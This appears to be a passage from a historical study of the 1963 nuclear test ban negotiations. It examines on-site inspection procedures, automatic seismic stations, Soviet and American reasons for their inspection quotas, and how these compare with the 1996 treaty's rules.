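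At the site, the inspectors would use their own instruments, and the host country would provide helicopters and trucks. The host could also send one observer for every inspector, so 28 Soviet officials might watch a team of 28.

The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from the search. The memorandum defined such an installation as a group of buildings or similar structures, which would have made it hard for the Soviets to close off a whole district. The other side could then search the rest of the area or cancel the visit without using up one of its seven inspections. A government could still abuse the rule by declaring an installation on top of its test site, but Stelle said that such abuse could be grounds for leaving the treaty.

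Khrushchev had accepted much of this before Stelle spoke. In his letter of 7 January, which the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament reprinted, he fully agreed with Kennedy's remarks about protecting defence sites. He also dropped his preference for inspecting only earthquake regions, as long as visits elsewhere counted against the quota. Seven search areas of the maximum size would have covered 3,500 square kilometres a year, or about one part in 6,400 of Soviet territory. But the Soviets would have had little control over where these areas were, which was harder to make up for with escorts and covered windows.

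### Searching for an underground explosion

Stelle wanted inspectors to move freely within the area and to search it from low-flying aircraft, on the ground and below the surface. According to the January outline, they would look for radioactive debris or other evidence of a nuclear explosion, and drill if necessary. The outline set no fixed limit on their stay, which would depend on the site and the work. By March the Americans had added a requirement that the team's leader announce any drilling within five weeks of the start of the inspection. The host would then admit more people and heavy equipment.

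In December 1959, during the technical talks in Geneva, Harold Brown had doubted that an inspection would find a test at all. The main difficulty is that the target is so small. A well-sealed explosion traps nearly all of its radioactivity in and around the cavity it makes in the rock. The Rainier test made a cavity about 20 metres in radius and some 270 metres down, which, seen from above, would take up about one part in 400,000 of a search area of 500 square kilometres. Inspectors could not find such a cavity by drilling at random, so they needed some sign on the surface showing where to drill.

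A large test might leave a visible mark on the surface. Foster told McCone that in Nevada a test of 10 to 20 kilotons in soft rock, at a depth of 1,000 feet (300 metres), would make the ground sink, and that this might be visible from aircraft. A smaller or deeper test might leave the surface intact. A government could also test in a mining district, where shafts, new roads and heaps of broken rock would attract less attention. McCone noted that the treaty would not let inspectors visit laboratories or testing areas to look for secret work on a future series of tests.

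These were good reasons to doubt that any single visit would produce proof. But a government planning a secret test could not be certain that the rock would stay sealed, and radioactive gas escaping through a crack would have given inspectors a trail to follow. Brown's doubt therefore reduces the value of an inspection, but the prospect of one could still have deterred a secret test.

### Procedures first or the number first

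The Soviets did not respond to these proposals, although Stelle said that Washington had informed them in both Geneva and Moscow and had asked for their position. They wanted to agree on the number of inspections before discussing how inspections would work. Macovescu of Romania, who spoke after Stelle on 13 March, returned to the errors in the American earthquake count and accused the Western delegations of hiding political aims behind a "scientific screen".

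The memorandum of 1 April was received no better. At the meeting where it was presented, the Polish and Soviet delegates talked about the test ban debate in the US Senate, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. A week later the Czechoslovak delegate said that this debate explained why the negotiations had produced nothing. Hansard's *Disarmament Geneva Conference* reports that the British minister Joseph Godber told Parliament there were still no counter-proposals by 29 April.

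The United States wanted to settle the inspection procedures before the number of inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted to settle the number first. Foster had told the Soviets on 16 January that agreeing on a quota would be futile if other parts of the procedure could block the inspections. The Soviets regarded the number as a political decision that they could make without knowing the size of the search area. They may also have worried that if they conceded the procedures first, they would still face the demand for seven inspections.

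The Americans were late in deciding what they wanted. On 12 February Wiesner was still listing the time limits, the size of the search area, and the size and nationality of the team among the points the treaty had to cover. Five days later Foster's deputy, Adrian Fisher, sent senior officials a paper on the American position for their meeting with Kennedy, without the annex on inspection procedure. In his covering note, which the State Department published, Fisher said they did not need the annex for the meeting and would receive it later. Between January and March the Americans changed the search area, the make-up of the team and the method of choosing events. Some of the Soviet silence in those weeks may have been reasonable caution about an offer that was still changing, but by April the Soviets had a written text and no longer had that reason for silence.

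In one exchange in January, the negotiators came close to linking the inspection procedures to the quota. After Foster described the procedures, Tsarapkin asked what it would take, on these points, to lower the quota. Foster specified no terms. He replied that the Soviets had never accepted more than three inspections since 1959, while the Americans had halved their demand, and that it was time for Moscow to respond.

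Tsarapkin's question was not an offer, and later in the same meeting he said that two or three inspections were enough. But Foster would have lost little by asking whether the Soviets would accept a larger search area or firmer drilling rights in exchange for fewer inspections. Instead, each government waited for the other to settle the part it cared about.

### Sealed stations

Scientists at the Pugwash conference in London had endorsed the use of automatic stations. Khrushchev wrote that British scientists had proposed the idea, but Kennedy replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal.

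In January, Foster's staff said each station would have one set of instruments for short-period waves and another for long-period waves, each recording movement in three directions. The station would also have a clock, a means of calibration, and storage for two or three months of data. Some seismometers might go into deep boreholes to avoid surface noise. The long-period instruments would have recorded the surface waves that seismologists soon used to tell explosions from earthquakes, so the stations might have proved more useful than the negotiators expected.

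The seal was meant to stop the host from altering the record. Khrushchev proposed that Soviet crews carry the sealed instruments between the stations and an international centre, which would replace them periodically. He was willing to let foreigners join these trips, with precautions against spying. The Americans wanted more access. Under Stelle's plan, people from the other side and from the international commission would collect the data and check the instruments up to eight times a year. If this meant eight visits to each of seven stations, foreigners would make 56 trips a year, compared with seven inspections. But they would go only to places the Soviets had approved in advance.

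Stelle also proposed a second, identical recorder outside the seal. The host would collect its data, perhaps once a week, and send them to the commission, which would pass them on to the other side. When the sealed record came out, analysts could compare the two records for signs of tampering. Kennedy had suggested that visiting observers also bring portable seismometers and set them up beside the permanent ones as a further check.

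The two governments wanted the stations for different purposes, which explains much of their dispute over how many to build. Khrushchev wanted them mainly to confirm that the Soviet Union's own stations were working, and a few would be enough for that. His three original sites were on quiet ground, two on crystalline rock near Kokchetav and Bodaibo and one in permafrost near Yakutsk. Kennedy wanted the stations to identify earthquakes, which required more stations, close to where the earthquakes happened.

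In January Khrushchev agreed to move one station to the Samarkand area and another to Seimchan, in the Soviet Far East. He refused to put one on the Kamchatka peninsula itself, because the ocean and volcanoes there would constantly shake the instruments. The argument was convenient, but it also described a real technical problem. Although a station closer to an earthquake receives a stronger signal, noise at the site can hide weak signals.

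The Americans saw the stations on their own territory much as Khrushchev saw those on his. Foster's staff assumed there would be ten in the United States, three of them in Alaska, and suggested placing most of them beside existing stations to check the data. According to Foster, the Americans also demanded ten in the Soviet Union in early February, before lowering the number to seven. When Fedorenko asked how the stations would affect the number of inspections, Foster said they would reduce the number of unidentified events, but he doubted that there was an exact relationship.

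Some American officials did not think the stations were worth arguing over. When Kennedy discussed the test ban with his senior advisers on 18 February, both Wiesner and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted no black boxes, according to McCone's handwritten notes. Wiesner was still telling Kennedy that he could do without them when he proposed the Kurile quota later that spring. Stelle, meanwhile, was publicly asking for seven. Wiesner may have underestimated what the long-period instruments could do, but if his advice was sound, the Americans were using bargaining power to seek stations they could easily have given up.

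### The inspection rules of the 1996 treaty

The April memorandum remained the official American position after 1963, but officials soon considered inspections without a quota. In July 1965 Foster proposed that a country suspicious of an event should first ask the other side for information. If the answer was not reassuring, the country could demand an inspection and leave the treaty if the other side refused. An accused country could also invite international inspectors to clear its name. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) described the plan in its history of these years.

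The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no quota for inspections either. Any party may request one, but at least 30 of the 51 member states on the Executive Council must vote to approve it. The Council has 96 hours from the request to decide. The table compares these rules, which come from Article IV of the treaty and its Protocol, with the American and British terms of 1963.

| | American and British terms, March and April 1963 | 1996 treaty |
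|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit | 7 in each nuclear country | None |
| Who decides | The other nuclear side | At least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council |
| Evidence | Seismic data that meet criteria in the treaty | Data from the international monitoring system, a country's own lawfully obtained technical information, or both |
| Largest search area | 500 sq km, up to 30 km long | 1,000 sq km, up to 50 km in any direction |
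| Arrival | After up to 19 days of preliminary steps, once a country designates an event | At the point of entry within 6 days of the request |
| Team | About 20 to 28, with about 14 from the other nuclear side | Up to 40, or more during drilling, with nobody from the requesting or inspected country |
| Drilling | The team's leader gives notice within 5 weeks | A majority of all Council members must approve |
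| Length of inspection | Not fixed in the January outline | 60 days from approval, with a possible extension of 70 |
| Protected places | Sensitive defence installations | Restricted sites of up to 4 sq km each and 50 sq km in total |

The 1996 rules bring back the vote that the quota was designed to avoid. No single country has a veto, but 22 Council members can block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. A country with many supporters on the Council might therefore avoid an inspection that its rival could have demanded by right under the 1963 terms. But a country that suspects a series of tests no longer has to ration its inspections over the year, as it would have under the quota.

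A quota also protects the host from harassment, because it limits how many inspections the other side can request. The 1996 treaty addresses harassment by letting the Council penalise frivolous or abusive requests. The Council can make the requesting country pay for the preparations, or suspend its right to request inspections.

An inspection under the newer rules would have a better chance of finding evidence of a test. The search area is twice as large, and a government can support its request with satellite images and other technical information as well as seismic data. The team also arrives sooner, which matters because xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep up from an underground test, loses half its activity about every five days. After the 79 days that the 1963 timetable allowed, less than one part in 30,000 would have been left.

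Under the treaty, the inspectors must then send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to stop it. Drilling requires a majority vote in favour, whereas in 1963 inspectors would only have had to announce it in time.

No country can yet request an inspection under these rules, because the treaty is not in force and there is no Executive Council to vote on a request.

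## Why Moscow would not go above three inspections

The Soviet Union never offered more than three inspections a year. Wiesner considered three possible reasons: Khrushchev had lost interest in a ban, was bargaining, or could not persuade his colleagues to accept a higher number. He assumed the Soviets also worried about security. Khrushchev usually gave the risk of spying as his reason. Most of his statements on the subject are known from reports by Western diplomats and visitors he was trying to influence, so they need to be checked against his actions.

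### Fear of spies

Khrushchev objected to foreign inspectors long before the Americans asked for seven visits. In May 1961 he told Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador, that control posts would be "merely spying organizations", according to the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*. He added that he would accept any kind of control if the West accepted his proposals for general disarmament.

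Khrushchev and Thompson talked for five hours on 25 July 1962, and Khrushchev kept returning to the U-2. He called sending such a plane across a frontier essentially an act of war. When Thompson defended an American plan to inspect disarmament one zone at a time, Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union had only a limited number of rocket bases and that the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. He added that the Americans would have to know how many missiles there were to begin with to check a 30 per cent cut.

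Three days later Thompson wrote, in a telegram the State Department has since published, that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, "but probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness." Thompson predicted that Khrushchev would accept no more than one or two inspections a year, and probably none.

Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", as quoted by the National Security Archive. This is probably the best single piece of evidence about his motives, because he had by then lost power and had no treaty to negotiate, and few leaders like to admit weakness.

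Khrushchev was also right that the Americans hoped to use inspections to learn about more than seismic events. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers privately discussed how important it was to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev probably never saw the record of that meeting, but in 1962 Thompson told him directly that any advantage the Soviets gained from secrecy was a "wasting asset", which is unlikely to have reassured him.

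The Soviet Union had already lost some of its secrecy. Khrushchev told Thompson that his own people had shown him photographs, apparently taken from satellites, in which he could see airfields, factories and even aircraft, but not what the factories made. In the months before March 1963, the KGB caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who had given the Americans and British important information about Soviet strategic forces. The case gave Khrushchev a new reason to suspect Western intentions. But Penkovsky's information also meant that Western governments already knew much of what Khrushchev wanted to hide, so a few inspectors would have added less to that knowledge than he feared.

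Fear of spies explains why Khrushchev preferred no inspections, but it explains less well why he would accept three and not four, since three teams could also include spies. Part of the answer may be his belief that a few visits were enough to deter cheating. If he really thought so, extra visits would have seemed useless for enforcing the ban, and he could easily have concluded that the Americans wanted them for spying.

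Khrushchev's remarks to Trevelyan, the British ambassador, on 6 March 1963 fit this reading. He dismissed the Western scientists' case for inspections as a cover for spying and said he "would add not a single one" to his offer. He was still willing to accept black boxes.

Khrushchev was willing to accept some foreign inspectors. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that on the day Khrushchev refused even one inspection for a test ban, he proposed control posts at railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads to warn of a surprise attack. He would let Western inspectors into these posts if Soviet inspectors could work in the West. When Harriman asked whether missile bases would be included, Khrushchev said no.

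He may have expected the West to refuse this offer. But the offer is consistent with Thompson's view that he worried most about his missiles. The Soviets would know in advance where inspectors at a railway junction would be, whereas a team investigating an unexplained tremor could go to almost any part of the country.

### What Khrushchev told Norman Cousins

Khrushchev gave a different kind of explanation to Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review* and co-chairman of SANE, an American group that campaigned against nuclear tests. Cousins first visited him in December 1962, on a private mission for the Vatican. Before the trip, Kennedy asked Cousins to make clear to Khrushchev that the United States wanted better relations and a test ban.

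In Moscow, Cousins talked to the playwright Alexander Korneichuk, a friend of Khrushchev's. Cousins (1971), in *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, recalled Korneichuk saying that Khrushchev needed agreements with the United States after withdrawing the missiles from Cuba. Khrushchev's supporters thought the withdrawal was statesmanlike, but others were waiting to see what he got in return.

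The next day Cousins watched Khrushchev defend the withdrawal before the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament. Khrushchev was answering the Chinese Communists, who accused him of abandoning Marxism-Leninism and called the United States a "paper tiger". He said the tiger had nuclear teeth.

Khrushchev also had critics close to him. In *Norman Cousins*, Cousins quoted Khrushchev as saying that during the Cuban missile crisis he asked his military advisers whether they could assure him that holding firm would not kill 500 million people. Khrushchev said they looked at him as though he were out of his mind or a traitor.

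Khrushchev met Cousins the following morning and said that the two countries should move "right away" to conclude a test ban. Five days later he sent Kennedy the offer of two or three inspections. Wittner describes Khrushchev's view of events in *Looking Back*, an article on Cousins's part in the treaty. Khrushchev had believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections, so he got the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. When Kennedy then asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed.

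Kennedy tried to repair the damage through Cousins. On 12 March 1963 he met Cousins at the White House for 80 minutes and asked him to see Khrushchev again. Cousins visited Khrushchev at his country retreat in April and found him angry and suspicious, especially about the number of inspections. After six hours Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's explanation that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was up to Kennedy.

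Washington knew that Khrushchev felt misled. On 15 April, the State Department told Kohler in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* that, if the subject came up when he and Trevelyan next saw Khrushchev, he should explain that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four inspections.

Other evidence from that spring suggests Khrushchev felt exposed. Kohler's *Telegram 2241 from Moscow, March 11* relays another part of the Trevelyan conversation, in which Khrushchev mentioned people who criticised him for his concessions over Cuba. He agreed he had made concessions and complained that Kennedy had made none. Trevelyan thought he was nervous about being caught between the United States and China.

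In early April Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, showed Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, a long and unfriendly message. According to the message, Khrushchev could not understand why the Americans refused two or three inspections. The National Security Archive's *April 5, 1963 Conversation between Secretary of State Dean Rusk*, a partial transcript of a White House tape, records Robert Kennedy's view that the message read like the work of a man who had been knocked down and wanted to prove he was tough.

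Thompson, who was at the meeting, said that Khrushchev was under pressure "on every side". Thompson did not think Khrushchev's position was shaky yet, but he saw a good chance that Khrushchev would become the scapegoat if he also lost Cuba.

All this makes Khrushchev's story plausible. Shortly after a humiliating retreat, he had persuaded his colleagues to go from no inspections to three by telling them that three would get a treaty. To ask them for five, he would have had to admit he had been wrong and propose another concession to the same government.

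The story that Khrushchev's colleagues would not let him give more comes from Khrushchev himself, and a negotiator who says this is in a stronger position to refuse. He also knew Cousins would report to Kennedy. The Americans who thought Khrushchev was in trouble were mostly judging from his own words. When one of them asked how much of the April message came from the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Thompson judged that it was Khrushchev's own. The message is good evidence that Khrushchev was angry, but it does not show that his colleagues would have refused a fourth inspection.

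The promise to his colleagues also cannot explain where the number came from, because the Soviets had already offered three inspections in 1960.

### Whether he still wanted a comprehensive ban

Moscow may not have wanted a ban and may have named a number it expected the Americans to refuse. Khrushchev had sometimes sounded indifferent to a ban. In May 1961 he told Thompson that it was "not of such great importance" and would not amount to disarmament.

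The Soviet Union had military reasons to continue testing. In September 1961 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told an American official that his country had conducted 70 tests and the United States more than a hundred. The American figure was closer to 200. American officials thought the Soviets wanted warheads that needed less nuclear material, and weapons that could destroy incoming missiles. In July 1962 Khrushchev told Thompson that a new series of tests would begin in early August. He said he hoped for a test ban, but Thompson took this to mean a ban after the series.

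By 1963 the Soviet wish to keep testing was less of an obstacle, at least for tests in the atmosphere. Khrushchev told Harriman in July that there had been enough tests and that it was hardly necessary to continue. The Soviets may still have wanted to test underground. McNamara had advised Kennedy in the summer of 1962 that a comprehensive ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in smaller weapons. Soviet generals could have reached the same conclusion, though this is a guess from the American side.

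Khrushchev's offer of December 1962 is the main reason to doubt that he was indifferent to a test ban treaty. He had refused all inspection for more than a year, and he gave up that position in writing. If he believed, as he said, that the Americans would accept two to four inspections, he must have expected them to accept his offer. Making it would then have been a large risk if he did not want the treaty.

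Khrushchev may have lost interest over the next few months, as the quarrel with China grew worse. *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, sent in the spring, suggested that he was trying either to bring Soviet and Chinese policy back together or to make Beijing take the blame if he failed. Military spending was also holding down Soviet living standards. Kennedy thought Khrushchev had too many problems to give the test ban proper attention, and that a sudden Western offer on the number of inspections might provoke a refusal.

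Thompson gave a similar account on 5 April. The Soviet leaders had just published a letter to the Chinese that listed a struggle against American imperialism as a subject for discussion. He thought they were considering a much harder line towards the West. He did not expect a real reconciliation with China, but he thought the two governments might push the quarrel "under the rug". While Khrushchev was trying to do so, another concession to Washington would have helped his Chinese critics.

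On 24 April Khrushchev may already have been returning to his old position. In *Telegram 2727 from Moscow, April 25*, Kohler discussed a disagreement with Trevelyan over the record of their meeting with Khrushchev the day before. Kohler's version recorded Khrushchev as saying that his government "could only agree on the basis of no inspections." Trevelyan wanted the sentence removed, but Kohler kept it because the American notes showed that Khrushchev had said it. If Kohler was right, Khrushchev was withdrawing the offer ten weeks before he did so in public.

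### Why a limited treaty suited him by July

Khrushchev had once thought that a limited ban would favour the West. When Kennedy and Macmillan proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, he called it a "dishonest deal", according to a document published by ICAAD. He said the Americans had been preparing for underground tests and would use them to improve their weapons. That November he proposed his own ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, but with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests. In July 1963 he agreed to a limited ban without the moratorium.

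The simplest reason Moscow would not go above three inspections is that the limited treaty required none. The treaty also met the public demand for an end to fallout. Khrushchev told Harriman that ending fallout would be a "big thing indeed", although it would not stop the arms race. The treaty also gave Khrushchev an agreement with the United States, which Korneichuk had said Khrushchev needed after the Cuban missile crisis.

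Khrushchev also wanted to spend less on weapons. He opened the July meeting by talking about the burden of military spending and later suggested that both sides freeze their military budgets at the 1963 level. The treaty itself saved little, but the CIA thought better relations in Europe could let him cut defence spending at home. It also listed stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and putting pressure on China as motives. The Soviets particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

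On 18 July Harriman sent the State Department what he called "a logical theory" of Khrushchev's interest in the treaty. He thought Khrushchev's main concern was his battle with the Chinese for influence over the international Communist movement. On this theory, China would refuse to sign, and if almost every other country signed, Khrushchev could isolate the Chinese on a subject that mattered greatly to poorer countries.

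A remark at a reception in the Polish embassy supported him. The wife of Gromyko, the Soviet Foreign Minister, told Kohler that the treaty would be a way to call Beijing "to account" when it first tested a nuclear weapon. The Chinese also saw the talks as directed against them. Their delegation, led by Deng Xiaoping, was attacking Soviet policy in separate talks with the Soviets at about the same time.

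Khrushchev avoided saying any of this to Harriman. When Harriman asked about China, Khrushchev looked around the table and asked where it was. He later argued that the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had nuclear weapons. The Americans were hoping to enlist him against the Chinese nuclear programme, so they may have been too ready to believe that he shared their aim. But Harriman's theory could still be right if Khrushchev did not fear a Chinese bomb, since he could have used the treaty to embarrass Beijing even if he thought it would not stop the Chinese from testing.

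The quarrel with China helps explain why Khrushchev wanted an agreement in July after being so unwilling to compromise in the spring. By July he had less to gain from appeasing the Chinese. But the quarrel does not explain why he refused inspectors, since a comprehensive treaty would have isolated China just as well. Perhaps he thought opening Soviet territory to Western inspectors would make it easier for the Chinese to accuse him of surrender, but no statement of his confirms this.

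### Secrecy, his colleagues, and what is still unknown

The Soviet desire for secrecy best explains why Moscow offered so few inspections. Khrushchev gave this reason over several years, before and after the Cuban crisis, and repeated it in his memoirs. It also fits his behaviour, since he accepted sealed instruments and inspectors at fixed posts but not teams that might need to go anywhere in the country.

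Khrushchev's trouble with his colleagues best explains why he did not go from three inspections to four or five after January 1963, though the case for this explanation is weakened by its heavy reliance on his own word. His letter of December 1962 is hard to reconcile with the idea that he never wanted a comprehensive ban, but by late April he may have decided that one was no longer worth the trouble.

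It is not clear whether the Soviet leadership set three as a limit or only approved the number Khrushchev proposed, whether he asked for more after Kennedy's reply, or whether the generals objected. Western reports of his conversations cannot settle these questions. They also cannot show what he would have done if Kennedy had offered five inspections in early January, before the two governments published their letters and Khrushchev decided that the Americans had misled him.

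## Why Washington held to seven inspections

Kennedy could lower the American figure whenever he chose, but he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The Committee of Principals advised him on arms control policy. It brought together the heads of the State Department, the Pentagon, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and Foster's disarmament agency, as well as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Foster's agency drafted the proposals. The Joint Chiefs could object in the committee and again before senators, and the National Security Archive judges that their testimony against a treaty would have doomed it.

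### How the Principals chose a number

The Principals had discussed the quota at length on 2 March 1961, when the United States was still demanding twenty inspections. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, March 2, among Rusk, McCloy, McNamara, Seaborg, Wiesner, Dulles*, McCloy told them that scientists could not name one correct figure and that there was "no magic" in twenty. He proposed ten inspections a year, plus one for every five eligible events above 50, up to twenty. He thought the country would be safe with fewer than twenty, but some congressional leaders considered twenty essential. Dean called the maximum of twenty "a political fact of life", because the United States had already proposed it in Geneva.

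Seaborg had a technical reason for wanting twenty inspections. He believed analysts could reduce the number of truly unidentified events to about twenty a year, so inspectors could visit every one. Wiesner also preferred to keep twenty, but as a sample. He said that sampling was a tremendous deterrent and that nobody needed to inspect every event.

By early 1963 Project Vela had reduced the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes, and Foster was ready to accept far fewer inspections. On 6 February, at Kennedy's direction, he went to see McCone. According to McCone's record, published by the State Department, Foster said that policy still called for ten inspections but that he would accept six. If intelligence eliminated half of the unidentified events, as he hoped, six inspections would cover at least 24 per cent of the rest, more than the 20 per cent the Americans had demanded in 1960.

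The agency's position paper of 14 February did not specify a number of inspections, but two days later the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that they understood the agency was prepared to fall back to five or six. The Chiefs, the main opponents of a lower figure, therefore knew about the fallback before Kennedy discussed the quota with his advisers on 18 February.

At that meeting McNamara accepted six inspections as enough, but Rusk did not want to reopen the question. The figure seven does not appear in McCone's notes, published by the State Department, but the Americans adopted it soon afterwards. It looks like a compromise between the six Foster and McNamara could accept and the eight to ten the United States had already offered publicly.

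### Certainty or deterrence

An older disagreement about what inspections had to achieve lay behind the argument over numbers. Under one standard, the United States had to be nearly certain of catching any violation, which would require visiting the site of almost every unidentified event. Under the other, the risk of discovery only had to be large enough to deter the Soviets from cheating, and a few visits might be enough.

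In March 1959 Herter told the Principals that Eisenhower wanted to be sure only of "a reasonable level of deterrence", according to the National Security Archive. This worried McCone, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who thought the concept was new. Two other officials replied that deterrence had been part of American thinking from the start, because everyone recognised that no system could be perfect.

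McCone was still applying the stricter standard in June 1959, when officials discussed making 100 inspections a year. The others thought 100 or even fewer would give a high probability of catching any violation. McCone suggested that 100 was not quite enough, because it would let inspectors visit every event above five kilotons but only about one in twenty of the smaller ones. Conservative Republicans in the Senate also wanted an ironclad system.

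Kennedy's public standard in 1963 fell between the two. On 6 March he told reporters that he would reject any treaty that let the Soviet Union conduct a series of undetected underground tests (Realtime1960s, *Highlights from President Kennedy's News Conference*, 1963). This standard left room for a single secret test. Wiesner had told the Principals in 1961 that one such test would not significantly change the balance of nuclear weapons.

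Even so, Kennedy was promising more than his proposal could guarantee, since seven random inspections could miss a whole series of tests. The Americans could keep his promise only if intelligence made them much better at choosing which events to inspect. Smith doubted that the low odds he had calculated would convince the American public.

### The Joint Chiefs, Teller and the Senate

The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected to seven inspections, but a higher number would not have satisfied them. Their main complaint was that the treaty would ban tests too small for the instruments to detect. They called this "an unpoliced moratorium". They wanted to ban only detectable tests and let both countries continue the smaller ones.

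The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasoned that the United States would obey a complete ban while the Soviets might go on testing in secret. In April, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* (1963), they argued that small underground tests could lead to better tactical weapons and to warheads for shooting down missiles. If the Soviets alone obtained a missile defence, they could put much more military pressure on the West. The Joint Chiefs therefore concluded that the draft treaty was not in the national interest.

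Their alternative would have kept small tests legal, allowing both countries to continue developing new weapons and sacrificing much of what Kennedy wanted from a comprehensive ban. But no inspection quota, however large, could have met their objection to the draft.

Foster answered them when the Principals met on 17 April. He said the Soviets could not know exactly how small a test had to be to escape detection, so they would have to be extremely cautious. The treaty also let the Americans request an inspection of an event of any size. The uncertainty would discourage tests near the detection limit, but it would do much less to discourage tests far too small to detect.

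Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had proposed something close to the Joint Chiefs' position in September 1958, before the first moratorium began. He wanted a treaty to allow tests that the monitoring system could not detect, or tests below a fixed size. His laboratory was particularly interested in small weapons. By 1963 he was a prominent public critic who argued that secret underground tests made a comprehensive ban unworkable. His interest in further testing suggests he would have opposed a ban however many inspections it allowed, though it does not make his argument wrong.

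The critics could reach the Senate through the Armed Services Committee's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by John Stennis of Mississippi. The committee's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, hearings from the 1961–62 Congress, opened with a promise to examine arms control "from a military point of view" as well as for its effect on foreign policy. In April 1963 the subcommittee was preparing new hearings and had called several officials from Foster's agency and the Pentagon. By mid-June it had supported the Joint Chiefs' objections to the comprehensive ban.

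The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses of Congress, oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission. The committee did not vote on treaties, but Seaborg, the commission's chairman, had warned in 1961 that the administration should consult it before settling on a position. After reading a letter that the commission sent the committee on 4 February 1963, McCone concluded that several lines of weapons research would need both underground and atmospheric tests.

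The committee also mattered because many members of Congress supported Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours. Seaborg wanted the treaty to allow several such explosions a year, each of up to about 50 kilotons, without showing the devices to the Soviets. McCone thought that giving up Plowshare might make the Senate less willing to accept a treaty. Wiesner pointed out that it was inconsistent to let the Soviets set off 50-kiloton explosions for supposedly peaceful purposes while worrying about small tests that nobody could detect. A treaty could therefore have met opposition in Congress even if everyone had accepted the inspection quota.

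Senator Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, told a Harvard audience in March 1963 that the Senate would probably reject a test ban that year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*. He added that the Senate was not the main obstacle to signing one. In September the limited treaty passed by 80 votes to 19, after the Joint Chiefs endorsed it with conditions. It would have failed if fifteen of those 80 senators had voted against it. A comprehensive treaty without the Joint Chiefs' support could easily have lost that many votes.

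### McNamara's argument and the surprise of 1961

At the April meeting, Rusk asked whether a test ban was still in the American interest. McNamara replied that the United States ran more risk without a treaty than with one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, April 17, among members of Committee of Principals*. He said he had seen no evidence in the previous 90 days that would change the basic American view.

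McNamara compared a treaty with what would happen if the talks failed, while the critics compared it with perfect Soviet compliance. Without a treaty, the Soviets could test as much as they liked and more countries might build a bomb. By his reasoning, some risk of Soviet cheating was acceptable as long as it was smaller than the risks of unrestricted testing.

This argument could also have justified fewer than seven inspections. If a treaty with seven was safer than no treaty, a treaty with five or three might have been too. McNamara did not address that possibility in April. To do so, he would have needed an estimate of how much the Soviets could gain from secret tests, and the government had not agreed on one.

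In February McCone had already written that neither France nor China would stop its programme, and he doubted that a treaty could control the spread of nuclear weapons, one of its supposed benefits. He also believed that the Soviets could carry out a useful series of underground tests at several locations without being caught. Scattering the tests might make them harder for intelligence to spot, but it would not change the odds that random inspections would reach one.

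The critics' best evidence came from 1961, when the Soviet Union prepared a large series of tests while negotiating in Geneva and observing the moratorium. The United States did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April. By 1963 the Joint Chiefs believed the Soviets had a substantial lead in very large weapons and knew more about the effects of high-altitude explosions.

Fulbright (1963), in *Mr. Fulbright. The On-Site Inspections*, defended the limited treaty in September as chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Senator Vance Hartke asked him what would happen if the Soviets broke the treaty as they had broken the moratorium, since the Americans would need several months to resume testing. Fulbright agreed that the Soviets had learned a great deal from their tests. But he had argued earlier in the debate that the tests had probably convinced them that they had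 roughly caught up in many important areas, giving them a reason to keep to a treaty.

The Soviet return to testing in 1961 was a good reason to keep American laboratories and test sites ready, but it did not show that the United States needed seven inspections instead of five. The Soviets announced that they would resume testing and exploded most of the weapons in the atmosphere, where other countries could detect them without on-site inspections. Inspecting suspicious tremors would not have revealed the preparations. The critics argued more convincingly that the Soviet government could plan a major test series in secret while its diplomats discussed a ban. If it did so again under a treaty, the Americans might lose months of testing before they could respond.

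Rusk and McNamara took this risk seriously. In April they wanted the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to plan more energetically for future tests. Rusk worried that the hope of a treaty was holding the planners back.

The Office of the Historian's *Actions Taken at Committee of Principals Meeting, April 17* (1963), the formal record of the meeting, describes a consensus that a treaty was still in the national interest, with a reservation from Taylor. McCone recalled much less agreement in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). He noted that only McNamara, Taylor and Rusk had taken a position, and that Rusk seemed lukewarm. Seaborg, McCone himself and Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had not spoken for or against the treaty. Almost none of Kennedy's senior advisers openly rejected his policy, but few were prepared to argue for it.

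### Macmillan asks for five

The British had pushed for a smaller quota since 1959. McCloy complained in 1961 that Macmillan had "pulled the rug out from under us" by telling Khrushchev that about eight inspections would be acceptable. Macmillan, however, wrote to Kennedy on 16 March 1963 that he had casually mentioned figures from twelve down to three, and that Khrushchev had treated this as a British proposal ever since.

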